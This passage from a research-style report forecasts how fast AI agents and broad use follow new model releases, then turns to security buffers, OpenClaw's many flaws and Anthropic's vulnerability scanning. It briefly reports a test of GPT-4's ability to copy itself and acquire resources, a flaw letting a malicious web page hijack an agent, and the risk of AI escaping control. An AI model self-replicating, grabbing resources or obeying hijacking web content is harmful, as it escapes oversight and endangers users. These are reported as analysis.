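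*t* = ln[(1 + *Fq*/*p*) / (1 − *F*)] / (*p* + *q*)

For household goods, *p* is typically about 0.03 a year and *q* about 0.38. At those rates, a product takes 4.2 years to reach a quarter of its eventual buyers. Coding agents spread much faster. Robbes and colleagues found traces of them in 22% of active GitHub projects 362 days after the first release of Claude Code. If *p* was 0.03 and every project will eventually adopt an agent, *q* must have been about 3.6, more than nine times the figure for household goods.

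Switching to a new model in an agent one already has should be faster still. For Model X, assume *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.40 per month. The result then depends heavily on the ceiling, which is the share of the product's users who will ever use the model:

| Ceiling | Time to reach 25% of all users |
|---|---|
| 80% | 72 days |
| 50% | 109 days |
| 30% | 198 days |
| 20% | never |

An expensive flagship can easily have a low ceiling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work, so many people may never need Astra. For Model X, the assumed chance that the ceiling is high enough for broad use is 65%. If it is, the assumed median time from Copilot support to broad use is 109 days, with a lognormal spread of *σ* = 0.80 because *p*, *q* and the ceiling are all guesses. The overall chance of broad use is then 26% within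 90 days of Copilot support and 48% within 180 days.

The Bass curve never falls, but interest in AI products sometimes does. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, propose a curve that adds fading curiosity to growing usefulness:

*A*(*t*) = *N*₀e^(−*αt*) + *U*(1 − e^(−*βt*))

Suppose 20% of users try Model X on the first day out of curiosity (*N*₀), this use declines at a rate of 2 per month (*α*), and lasting use grows towards 40% (*U*) at a rate of 0.3 per month (*β*). Total use falls to about 12.5% after three weeks, then recovers and passes 25% after a little over three months. Alpay and Alpay compared their curve with alternatives on synthetic data, so it is plausible but not established. It still shows why the broad-use question requires four weeks in a row, because a lower threshold, such as 15% in any one week, would count first-day curiosity as broad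 use.

### Step 4: combine the stages

Nobody can use an agent on Model X before gaining access to the model, and broad use can't come before there is an agent. So the forecast splits into three factors:

*P*(broad use by *t*) = *P*(public access by *t*) × *P*(agent by *t*, given access) × *P*(broad use by *t*, given an agent)

Some evidence suggests that splitting a question into smaller ones helps. Bosse and colleagues had an AI system forecast 500 of their questions twice, once directly and once after working through three to five smaller questions. The forecasts that used the smaller questions were slightly more accurate. However, the system researched the smaller questions about two days later than the main ones, which may have given those forecasts a small advantage.

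Each stage in the forecast has only the time left after the earlier stages, but the common mistake is to give every stage the full period. If the public gets access only on day 63, for example, users have 27 days left to take up the model by day 90. The separate estimates for day 90 are 93% for access, 95% for Copilot support and 26% for broad use. Multiplying them gives 23%, which is too high because it allows the full 90 days for every stage.

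To allow for this, the forecaster calculates a result for each possible access date and averages the results. The forecaster assumes that if Copilot does not add the model on the day of public access, it has a 50% chance of adding it 30 days later and otherwise does not add it within the 180 days.

| Public access | Chance | Days left until day 90 | Copilot support by day 90 | Broad use by day 90 |
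|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10 in 14 | 90 | 95% | 25% |
| Day 13 | 1 in 14 | 77 | 95% | 20% |
| Day 63 | 1 in 14 | 27 | 91% | 2% |
| Day 73 | 1 in 14 | 17 | 91% | 1% |
| After day 180, or never | 1 in 14 | none | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | | 88% | 19% |

Repeating this for each deadline gives the forecast for Model X. Day 0 is the day the developer first announces outside access, even if only a few partners get it.

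| Event | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent the public can use | 77% | 77% | 84% | 91% | 91% |
| Support in GitHub Copilot | 65% | 65% | 75% | 88% | 89% |
| Broad use (25% of one product's users) | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 19% | 40% |
| Open-weight equivalent | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 22% | 62% |

The first row is set at a 98% chance that someone has an agent running within a day of public access. The rule of succession gives 92% for ten cases out of ten, but it doesn't account for how many developers have a harness ready. In this row, o3 counts as a case with no delay because the public could use it inside Deep Research straight away. The developer's own product has no separate row because, in recent releases, it has often been the first agent.

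The last row assumes that the open model can be running in a harness within a few days of its weights' release. Copilot can be the harness, since GitHub began rolling out the open-weight Kimi K3 there in August 2026.

On these assumptions, agents built on a downloadable model are more likely to match Model X within 180 days than Model X is to reach broad use in one product. A different definition of broad use could easily reverse this order. Still, a security team that waits for signs of broad use before preparing for open-weight agents may prepare too late.

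### Step 5: adjust for the release at hand

The forecast so far is for a typical flagship. The next table shows how the forecast shifts when the forecaster learns something about Model X or changes an assumption.

| Change | Copilot by day 7 | Copilot by day 90 | Broad use by day 90 | Broad use by day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 65% | 88% | 19% | 40% |
| Everyone gets access on day 0 | 91% | 95% | 25% | 45% |
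| Only selected partners get access on day 0 | near 0% | 69% | 6% | 27% |
| Access delays based only on releases since April 2026 | 52% | 81% | 17% | 37% |
| Low price | 65% | 88% | 36% | 60% |
| Large gain in capability | 45% | 82% | 19% | 44% |

Access terms matter most in the first week. The 65% forecast for day 7 averages two very different situations, and the developer's announcement will show which one applies. A forecaster should therefore prepare a forecast for each situation in advance and pick one on day 0. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend conditional forecasts like these to policymakers, because a single probability doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome.

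A forecast should partly discount promises of wider access. Bosse and colleagues noticed that big institutions almost never carry out a plan within three months of announcing it. They were thinking mainly of governments and bodies like the EU, and AI laboratories can be much faster. Google promised to release Carbon broadly as soon as possible and did so in 13 days.

The fourth row uses only the five releases since April 2026. Two of them started with selected partners, compared with three of the twelve since February 2025. The rule of succession then gives a 57% chance of public access on day 0 instead of 71%. It is hard to say which estimate is better, because the recent cases are more relevant but there are only five of them.

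Price affects broad use far more than the first agent, because a single developer can afford to test an expensive model. Rojas reports that Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of Astra's $8 and $40. If Model X launched at a price more like Sol's, the ceiling on its use would probably be higher. The low-price row uses an 80% chance that the ceiling is high enough and a median of 72 days, which nearly doubles the chance of broad use by day 90. The forecaster should compare cost per finished task as well as price per token. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

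A large gain in capability gives people more reason to switch, as Opus 4.5 seems to have done, but it also makes a restricted release more likely. Anthropic and Google held back Mythos Preview and Carbon because of what they could do in cyberattacks. The last row assumes a 50% chance of a restricted start and an 80% chance that the ceiling is high enough. The two changes almost cancel out for broad use, but the chance of Copilot support in the first week falls by 20 percentage points.

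This forecast does not adjust for the time of year. Agents might become available sooner after a January release, since people are back at work and some companies have new budgets, and the number of projects using coding agents did grow quickly at the start of 2026. But that was only one January, and it followed the release of two strong models. There is a stronger case for expecting delays when a model is released just before the holidays, such as on December 23.

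### Step 6: score the result

The forecaster should save the question and the probabilities in a dated record before day 0. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once people can forecast on it, and leaving the question unchanged also helps someone forecasting alone.

The usual score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

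Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If everyone gets Model X on day 0 and Copilot adds it the same day, the five forecasts in the Copilot row score 0.1225, 0.1225, 0.0625, 0.0144 and 0.0121, averaging 0.067. If public access and Copilot support both come on day 63 instead, the first three forecasts will have favored the wrong outcome and the average is 0.287, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Because all five scores depend on a single date, they provide much less evidence than five independent tests would.

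A score means little without a comparison. In the tests by Bosse and colleagues, about 29% of the questions ended in Yes. Someone who knew this and answered 29% to every question would have scored 0.207, while the best AI model scored 0.134 and the weakest 0.179. For Copilot support, a suitable comparison would be a forecaster who always says 91%, the estimate for a model with immediate public access. If the staged forecast doesn't score better than that over several releases, the extra work on access isn't improving the forecast.

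Bosse and colleagues also separate the score into parts that show what went wrong, including calibration (whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time) and refinement (whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen). GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but had a worse overall score, because it was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

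One release can't show whether the method works. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The worse forecaster gets the better score on any one question 30% of the time. The average difference between their scores is 0.01 per question, but the difference varies by about 0.09 by chance. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. Three laboratories release far fewer flagship models than that, so the forecaster also needs to ask about other tools and smaller models.

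### What the arithmetic can't fix

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters of advanced AI have few settled forecasts with which to check their calibration. Forecasts of agent availability can be checked within months, but they are still based on little data. The estimate of long access delays for Model X uses only three releases, and no release has yet provided data for estimating the wait for broad use.

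Any record built from well-known agents such as Auto-GPT is also biased by which agents became famous. Copilot's notices mostly avoid this problem because GitHub dates them regardless of how much interest the model attracts. However, a forecast for a tool without early access to new models should assume a longer wait than Copilot's.

Frequent releases leave no period in which to observe the effect of one model alone. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, less than the 109 days that the example assumes a typical successful model would need to reach broad use. Copilot added GPT-6 Astra three days after Fable 5.1, so someone who began using agents more that week could have been responding to either. A forecast can account for early replacement by counting later versions in the same line, but separating the effects of overlapping releases would require data on which model each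 person selected.

Conditions can also change faster than new cases accumulate. In May 2026, a forecaster had no example of a government order that shut off a frontier model three days after its release. By July there was one, and no formula could have predicted it from the earlier dates. Another such order, a shortage of computing power, or a decision by GitHub to drop a supplier could make the forecast for Model X wrong in ways that the twelve access cases don't show. The 7% chance assigned to the model staying restricted covers some of this risk, but a cautious forecaster might reasonably double that figure.

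## How well have earlier forecasts done?

Over the past two years, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI models would improve and how much money they would earn. Company leaders were too optimistic about how soon agents would do ordinary office work. None of the best-known forecasts predicted the number of days between a named model's release and a working agent, so forecasts of this lag have no track record. The nearest substitutes are predictions of how far downloadable models would trail closed ones.

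### What OpenAI asked before releasing GPT-4

According to the *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023), OpenAI worried before releasing GPT-4 about "acceleration risk", meaning that the launch could draw rivals into a race, lower safety standards and bring forward more powerful systems. It asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changing the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect measurable signs of this risk.

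The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months, or launching it more quietly than GPT-3, would reduce acceleration. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait six more, so nobody can observe the effect of the extra delay. The system card gives no probabilities and doesn't name the indicators, so even the forecasts for the actual launch can't be scored. OpenAI called its method "still experimental".

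Forecasts about a choice can't all be checked, because only one option is taken. A laboratory could partly solve this problem by publishing forecasts for every option, including the one it chooses, so that at least the forecasts for that option can be scored.

OpenAI already doubted that keeping quiet would achieve much, because it had learned from recent launches that low publicity has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability. It didn't name those launches, but ChatGPT, then less than four months old, fits the description. Another limit soon became clear with Auto-GPT, which became famous through a demo by Toran Richards, whose publicity OpenAI did not control.

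In the system card, OpenAI also predicted that GPT-4 would help others develop applications faster, and that these applications would often solve more complex tasks than the model could alone. This was right, but too vague to deserve much credit because it had no date or threshold.

OpenAI had good reason to expect agents soon, because its testers had already built some. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, put early versions of GPT-4 in a simple loop that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The center found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own. Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemistry literature and finding compounds for sale. These agents were private, so they don't change the 16-day gap between the releases of GPT-4 and Auto-GPT, but they show that a developer can learn a lot about the first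 agents before outsiders have the model.

### Agents at work in 2025

On January 6, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies", as NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported. Kevin Weil, the company's product chief, expected ChatGPT to start doing real-world tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

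A year later, Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. In one example, ChatGPT Agent, a product for general errands, spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Andrej Karpathy, who had praised "AutoGPTs" in 2023, was now talking about the "Decade of the Agent" instead of the year of the agent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks Altman's prediction as missed.

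That verdict is fair for hotel bookings but harsh for software, where Newport accepts that agents worked well. Altman wrote "may" and didn't say which companies or what kind of work he meant, or how much change would be material, so people can still disagree about whether his forecast came true.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, did better by treating personal assistants separately from coding and research agents. It predicted that in mid-2025 assistants able to order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet would "struggle to get widespread usage", while coding and research agents would begin to transform their professions, with the best ones costing hundreds of dollars a month.

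*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) rates both predictions as broadly correct. It cites a September 2025 report that Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year and that its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The AI Futures Project was grading its own scenario and may have been lenient, but Newport, who was skeptical of such predictions, described 2025 in much the same way.

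They were less accurate about speed. In the scenario, models solved 85% of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, though giving each prediction equal weight produces a mean of 75%. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, after dropping some older predictions from the comparison.

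Success rates for AI predictions in general depend heavily on who picks the predictions. AI Forecast Ledger tracks the most prominent ones, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Predictions usually become prominent by being bold, so the Ledger's 20% probably understates how well ordinary forecasters do.

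### Open models catching up

*AI 2027* came closest to correctly forecasting one of the waits. In its scenario, an open-weight model has matched Agent-0, the leading public model of late 2025, by early 2026. If we treat Claude Opus 4.5 as Agent-0, this was about right, because Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on agent benchmarks in mid-April, 4.8 months after Opus 4.5's release. If we use GPT-5.2 instead, the match came in June, so the scenario was somewhat early.

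The scenario also put China's leading company about six months behind in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls this "basically right", although a composite of many benchmarks put the gap at four months. The update says the composite probably overstates Chinese models' capabilities, because a four-month gap would have meant a Chinese equal of Claude Mythos Preview by August, and it reports none.

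Other forecasters expected open models to do much worse. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, put the leading companies "a year or two ahead" of open models in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He thought this was already true and would stay true. But by Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it was released a few months earlier. Alexander may have been counting the companies' unreleased models, which would lengthen the gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* went further and predicted that open models would fade. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) calls this the essay's clearest miss.

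In June 2026, Jamie Dborin of the company Doubleword published a prediction that erred in the other direction. He plotted the open-weight lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around December 3, 2026, though Dborin joked about the result.

The rest of the post gave evidence against the prediction. Dborin repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the average gap had stayed just under five months. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks the gap had grown moderately. Doubleword's post therefore supports both the forecast that open models would catch up by Christmas and the forecast that they would stay about five months behind and perhaps slip further.

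On December 3, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. The trend line had implied no gap by then, so it was 93 days too low. A forecast of five months, or about 150 days, would have been closer, at 57 days too high.

Neither comparison is exact, because Raschka used a different index. Still, a gap of zero would have required an open model to match the best closed one, and on his index Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind Claude Fable 5.2. Amazon's Ergo came out that week, but it was even further behind.

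On Raschka's index, the gap rose and then fell, ending only seven days shorter than it began. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, was 71 days behind at launch. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Nobody would have extrapolated those figures to zero. The steady decline that Dborin plotted was due in large part to the choice of index, and probably also to coding. The coding trend is the relevant one for a forecast about coding agents, and it does suggest a short wait.

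### Capability and revenue

Most forecasts that have been checked for accuracy are about test scores and money. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

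Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers an earlier survey by the AI Digest newsletter, in which 421 people forecast AI progress through the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

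| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September | Todd |
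| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Task length completed 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April | Todd |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Todd |
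| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |

The revenue figures are annualized, meaning that they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

The AI Digest respondents did well on test scores, which shows that better forecasts were possible. They expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting in August 2025, expected only 32% by the end of 2026, even though he expected faster progress than most of the panel. He blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also failed to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

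Some of Todd's forecasts were too low, but not all. His median forecast of $225 billion for revenue at the leading companies by the end of 2026 now looks too high. His forecast of six hours for task length, which most forecasters put at three, seems to be on track.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress before LEAP. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included questions about AI scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that later occurred, and experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

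One forecast about an agent with an ordinary harness failed in the same way. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that no model without special training or extra help from its harness would play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and a Fable model finished another in June in about 50 hours.

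LEAP has asked about subjects close to the spread of agents. Its fourth wave included questions about AI research and hiring at technology companies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the eighth wave, panelists updated an earlier forecast and predicted METR's time horizons, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A question about the number of days between a model's release and its appearance in a named agent would fit easily into either wave and resolve much sooner than most.

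### Do these errors carry over to the spread of agents?

Forecasters have underestimated AI, which is some reason to expect agents to become widely available at an earlier date than forecast, but little reason to expect a shorter lag between a new model's release and that date.

A forecast can be wrong about when agents become available but right about the lag after a model's release, because faster progress brings both the release and the agents forward. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 expected agents that reliably finish three-hour tasks to be available at the end of 2026, assuming that a good enough model would be released that December and that agents would run on it the same day. If the model was instead released in April 2026 and agents did run on it the same day, the forecast date was about eight months too late, but the assumed lag of zero days was right.

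A surprisingly strong model can take longer to become widely available. Mythos Preview's safer public successor came 63 days after it, and a forecaster who shortened the expected lag to correct for past underestimates would have made that forecast worse.

Broad use is different because people need reasons to change how they work. Only one question in the table, on the share of work tasks done with AI help, measures use directly. The outcome was about 43% above the usual forecast, compared with 90% for revenue at the end of 2025. Both outcomes were higher than forecast, which is some evidence that use also spreads faster than people expect. But this is a single question, the outcome fell within Todd's own forecast range, and the question covers any use of AI, including asking a chatbot to fix a paragraph.

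Revenue is a poor guide to how many people use agents. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8 times in 2025, which could have come from new customers or from heavier use by existing ones. A few programmers who run agents all day can bring in a lot of money. The error in the revenue forecast is therefore better evidence of how much work agents do than of how many people use them.

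Better test scores did not guarantee useful products either. Models beat the forecast for OSWorld by more than 12 points in the same year that Newport's example agent got stuck on a drop-down menu. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the skeptics predict. Epoch AI largely agrees, though revenue may be an exception.

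Forecasts of AI's effects on society were often right or too high. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%.

AI researchers expect a delay of decades between capability and full use, but their estimates are unstable. Sarma and colleagues discuss a survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but to automate all labor only by 2116, a gap of 69 years. In the survey a year earlier, the gap was 104 years. Nobody can check either forecast yet, but a change of 35 years in one year suggests that respondents had no firm basis for their estimates. The order and wording of the questions may also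 have affected their answers.

Forecasters could easily repeat Todd's mistake about percentages with agents. When use spreads by imitation, going from 2% of users to 4% can take as long as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees 4% after two months and extends a straight line will underestimate later use. Once use gets close to its ceiling, forecasters can also overestimate it.

For Model X, the hypothetical January 2027 release, this record supports a wider range for broad use and perhaps a slightly higher estimate, but it gives no reason to change the forecast for Copilot support. Forecasters could check whether they consistently overestimate or underestimate the lag by predicting it before each release. Anyone who had done this for Copilot since February 2025 would already have at least nine scored forecasts.

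## How much time does the lag leave for safeguards?

When a new model can do something dangerous, the lag before everyone can use it is the time left to prepare for its misuse. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

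The time available for safeguards comes from restrictions on access and from the months open-weight models take to catch up. Building an agent adds almost nothing to it. In the best-documented case of 2026, defenders had a little under five months. Some companies used that time to fix hundreds of flaws in their own products, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software could not keep up.

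### The adaptation buffer

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly see that AI will soon have a dangerous ability, and it ends when that ability is widely available:

*B* = *t*(wide availability) − *t*(clear forecast)

Toner argues that the buffer always ends. The first model with a given ability takes enormous computing power to train, but the amount needed to match it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking like this, she writes, inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Governments may be able to track who is training the most powerful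 models, but they can't permanently keep a given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone who would abuse it.

So Toner wants them to use the buffer to make society harder to hurt. Against cyberattacks, they could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software before attackers have equivalent models, and plan how to recover from attacks. Against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and fund vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these lists as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that such adaptation should complement attempts to control what models can do.

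A lag of a few months is long enough to put some safeguards in place but far too short for others. A company can require a second login step within days, while developing a universal flu vaccine could take many years.

Restrictions on a model lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, and better forecasts lengthen it by making it start earlier. Toner gives the example of trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She thinks the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because such trials had given a clear enough warning.

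The buffer can also shrink without warning. Someone might discover a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking, and everyone with a downloaded copy could immediately use it. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### OpenClaw spread before its safeguards

The lag gave OpenClaw's users no extra time for safeguards, because much of the danger came from the agent software rather than from a new ability in the model. Users gave the program access to their email, files and command line, so anyone who took control of it could reach all three.

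Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, and it went viral in late January 2026. On January 28, Cisco security researchers Chang, Narajala and Habler warned about it. Cisco had tested an outside developer's add-on and found that it sent out data without the user's knowledge, according to UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026). In late January the project also patched a flaw that let a malicious web page take over a user's OpenClaw. The flaw became public on February 3, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, which reported no known widespread attacks using it.

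Researchers then found hundreds more flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 73 security advisories (notices describing a flaw) from January 31 to February 16, another 150 in the rest of February, and 247 from March 1 to April 15. By May 15 the total was 602, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), and the pace had fallen from more than 12 a day in late February to between four and five. These numbers partly reflect how many people were looking, but Suwansathit and colleagues point out that this attention came before the project had a mature process for handling reports.

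On February 5, VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* reported that China's industry ministry had found people running OpenClaw with weak security settings. On March 10, the national cyber emergency team called OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile", according to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026). By then, all of China's major cloud platforms offered one-click installation.

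The next day, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned companies had received notices against installing it on office devices. Some notices banned it, while others only required approval first, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Several recipients had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so officials evidently expected some use. The same week, Tencent announced products built on OpenClaw.

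Security companies took slightly longer. Cisco (2026) scheduled DefenseClaw, a free tool that records what an OpenClaw agent does, for release on March 27. Someone who installed OpenClaw when it went viral would have run it for about two months without that tool. OpenClaw has a sandbox that isolates risky code from the rest of the computer, but it was still off by default in OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August.

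### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of the buffer, because Anthropic deliberately gave defenders a head start. It announced the model on April 7, 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 brought the same level of cyber skill to open weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If it kept to that schedule, the buffer lasted 143 days. (Epoch AI's estimate of GLM-5.3's lag in cybersecurity, six to seven months, is somewhat longer.)

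Anthropic used the time to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published 45 days into the buffer, reports that the company had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and that they had patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to check each one, write a report, and design and release a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

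The company says it patches a serious flaw in two weeks on average. If that average leaves out flaws that are still unpatched, the true figure is longer.

By early September, when the weights of GLM-5.3 were probably out, most of the backlog was still unfixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic had listed 26,153 possible flaws, of which only about a tenth had reached a maintainer. Anthropic marked 202 as fixed in its public ledger and 421 on its dashboard, both below 2% of the total.

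Those percentages make the effort look worse than it was, because nobody had checked most of the findings and many were probably minor. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The security expert Schneier (2026) complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to judge the results. Anthropic says publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. Withholding them is standard practice, but that doesn't explain why the ledger and the dashboard disagree.

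Companies that could fix their own code did not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report, and they did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on public sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

| Safeguard | Time taken | Counted from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
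| Chinese ministry's warning about OpenClaw | 8 days | Cisco's warning | VOI |
| Patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 14 days on average | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Reported Chinese restrictions on OpenClaw | 42 days | Cisco's warning | Bloomberg Law |
| Planned release of DefenseClaw | 58 days | Cisco's warning | Cisco |
| Usual time before disclosing an unpatched flaw | 90 days | Discovery | Anthropic |

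Each of these fits into 143 days only if the work starts early. A flaw discovered after May 30 would still have been within its 90 days on August 28. Users also need time to install a patch.

A wave of serious disclosures in October 2026 became known to some people as "Black October". The most important concerned a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups found it using GPT-5.6 Sol. The plan was to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but Dan Lorenc released the fix more than six hours early. He said one of the original researchers had told his team that something was coming in PHP, and that the team found the same flaw independently that night. If a team can find a flaw in one evening from a hint, keeping it secret protects users for much less time than the 90-day convention assumes.

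### What developers disclose about agents

When an existing agent gets a new model, users can rarely find out whether anyone has tested the two together. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index disclosed no internal safety results. Only four had system cards (reports on a system's abilities and risks) about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 of the agents.

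Even among the 13 most autonomous agents, only four disclosed safety assessments, according to heise's *AI agents*. Of all 30 agents, four had no documented way to stop them once they were running.

Missing information doesn't prove that developers skipped the tests. Staufer and colleagues used only public documents and correspondence with developers, and just four companies sent substantive comments. But a bank choosing an agent has much the same information. The figures describe the end of 2025, and some developers may have published more since.

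Known flaws in agent software are also accumulating. Boysel's July 2026 study for the Agentic AI Foundation, which covered 116 open-source projects, found that unpatched vulnerabilities had grown about 2.6 times since December 2025, to roughly 9,200 in June. That implies a net increase of more than 900 a month. Frameworks and infrastructure accounted for nearly half of the vulnerabilities, averaging 137 per project. A flaw in one of these projects can affect every agent built on it.

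Part of the rise comes from wider automated scanning, which finds old flaws that nobody had noticed. The study does not separate old flaws from new ones, so the software may not have become 2.6 times less safe. But a flaw becomes easier to exploit once it is public, and the maintainers' backlog was growing.

### What tests before release can miss

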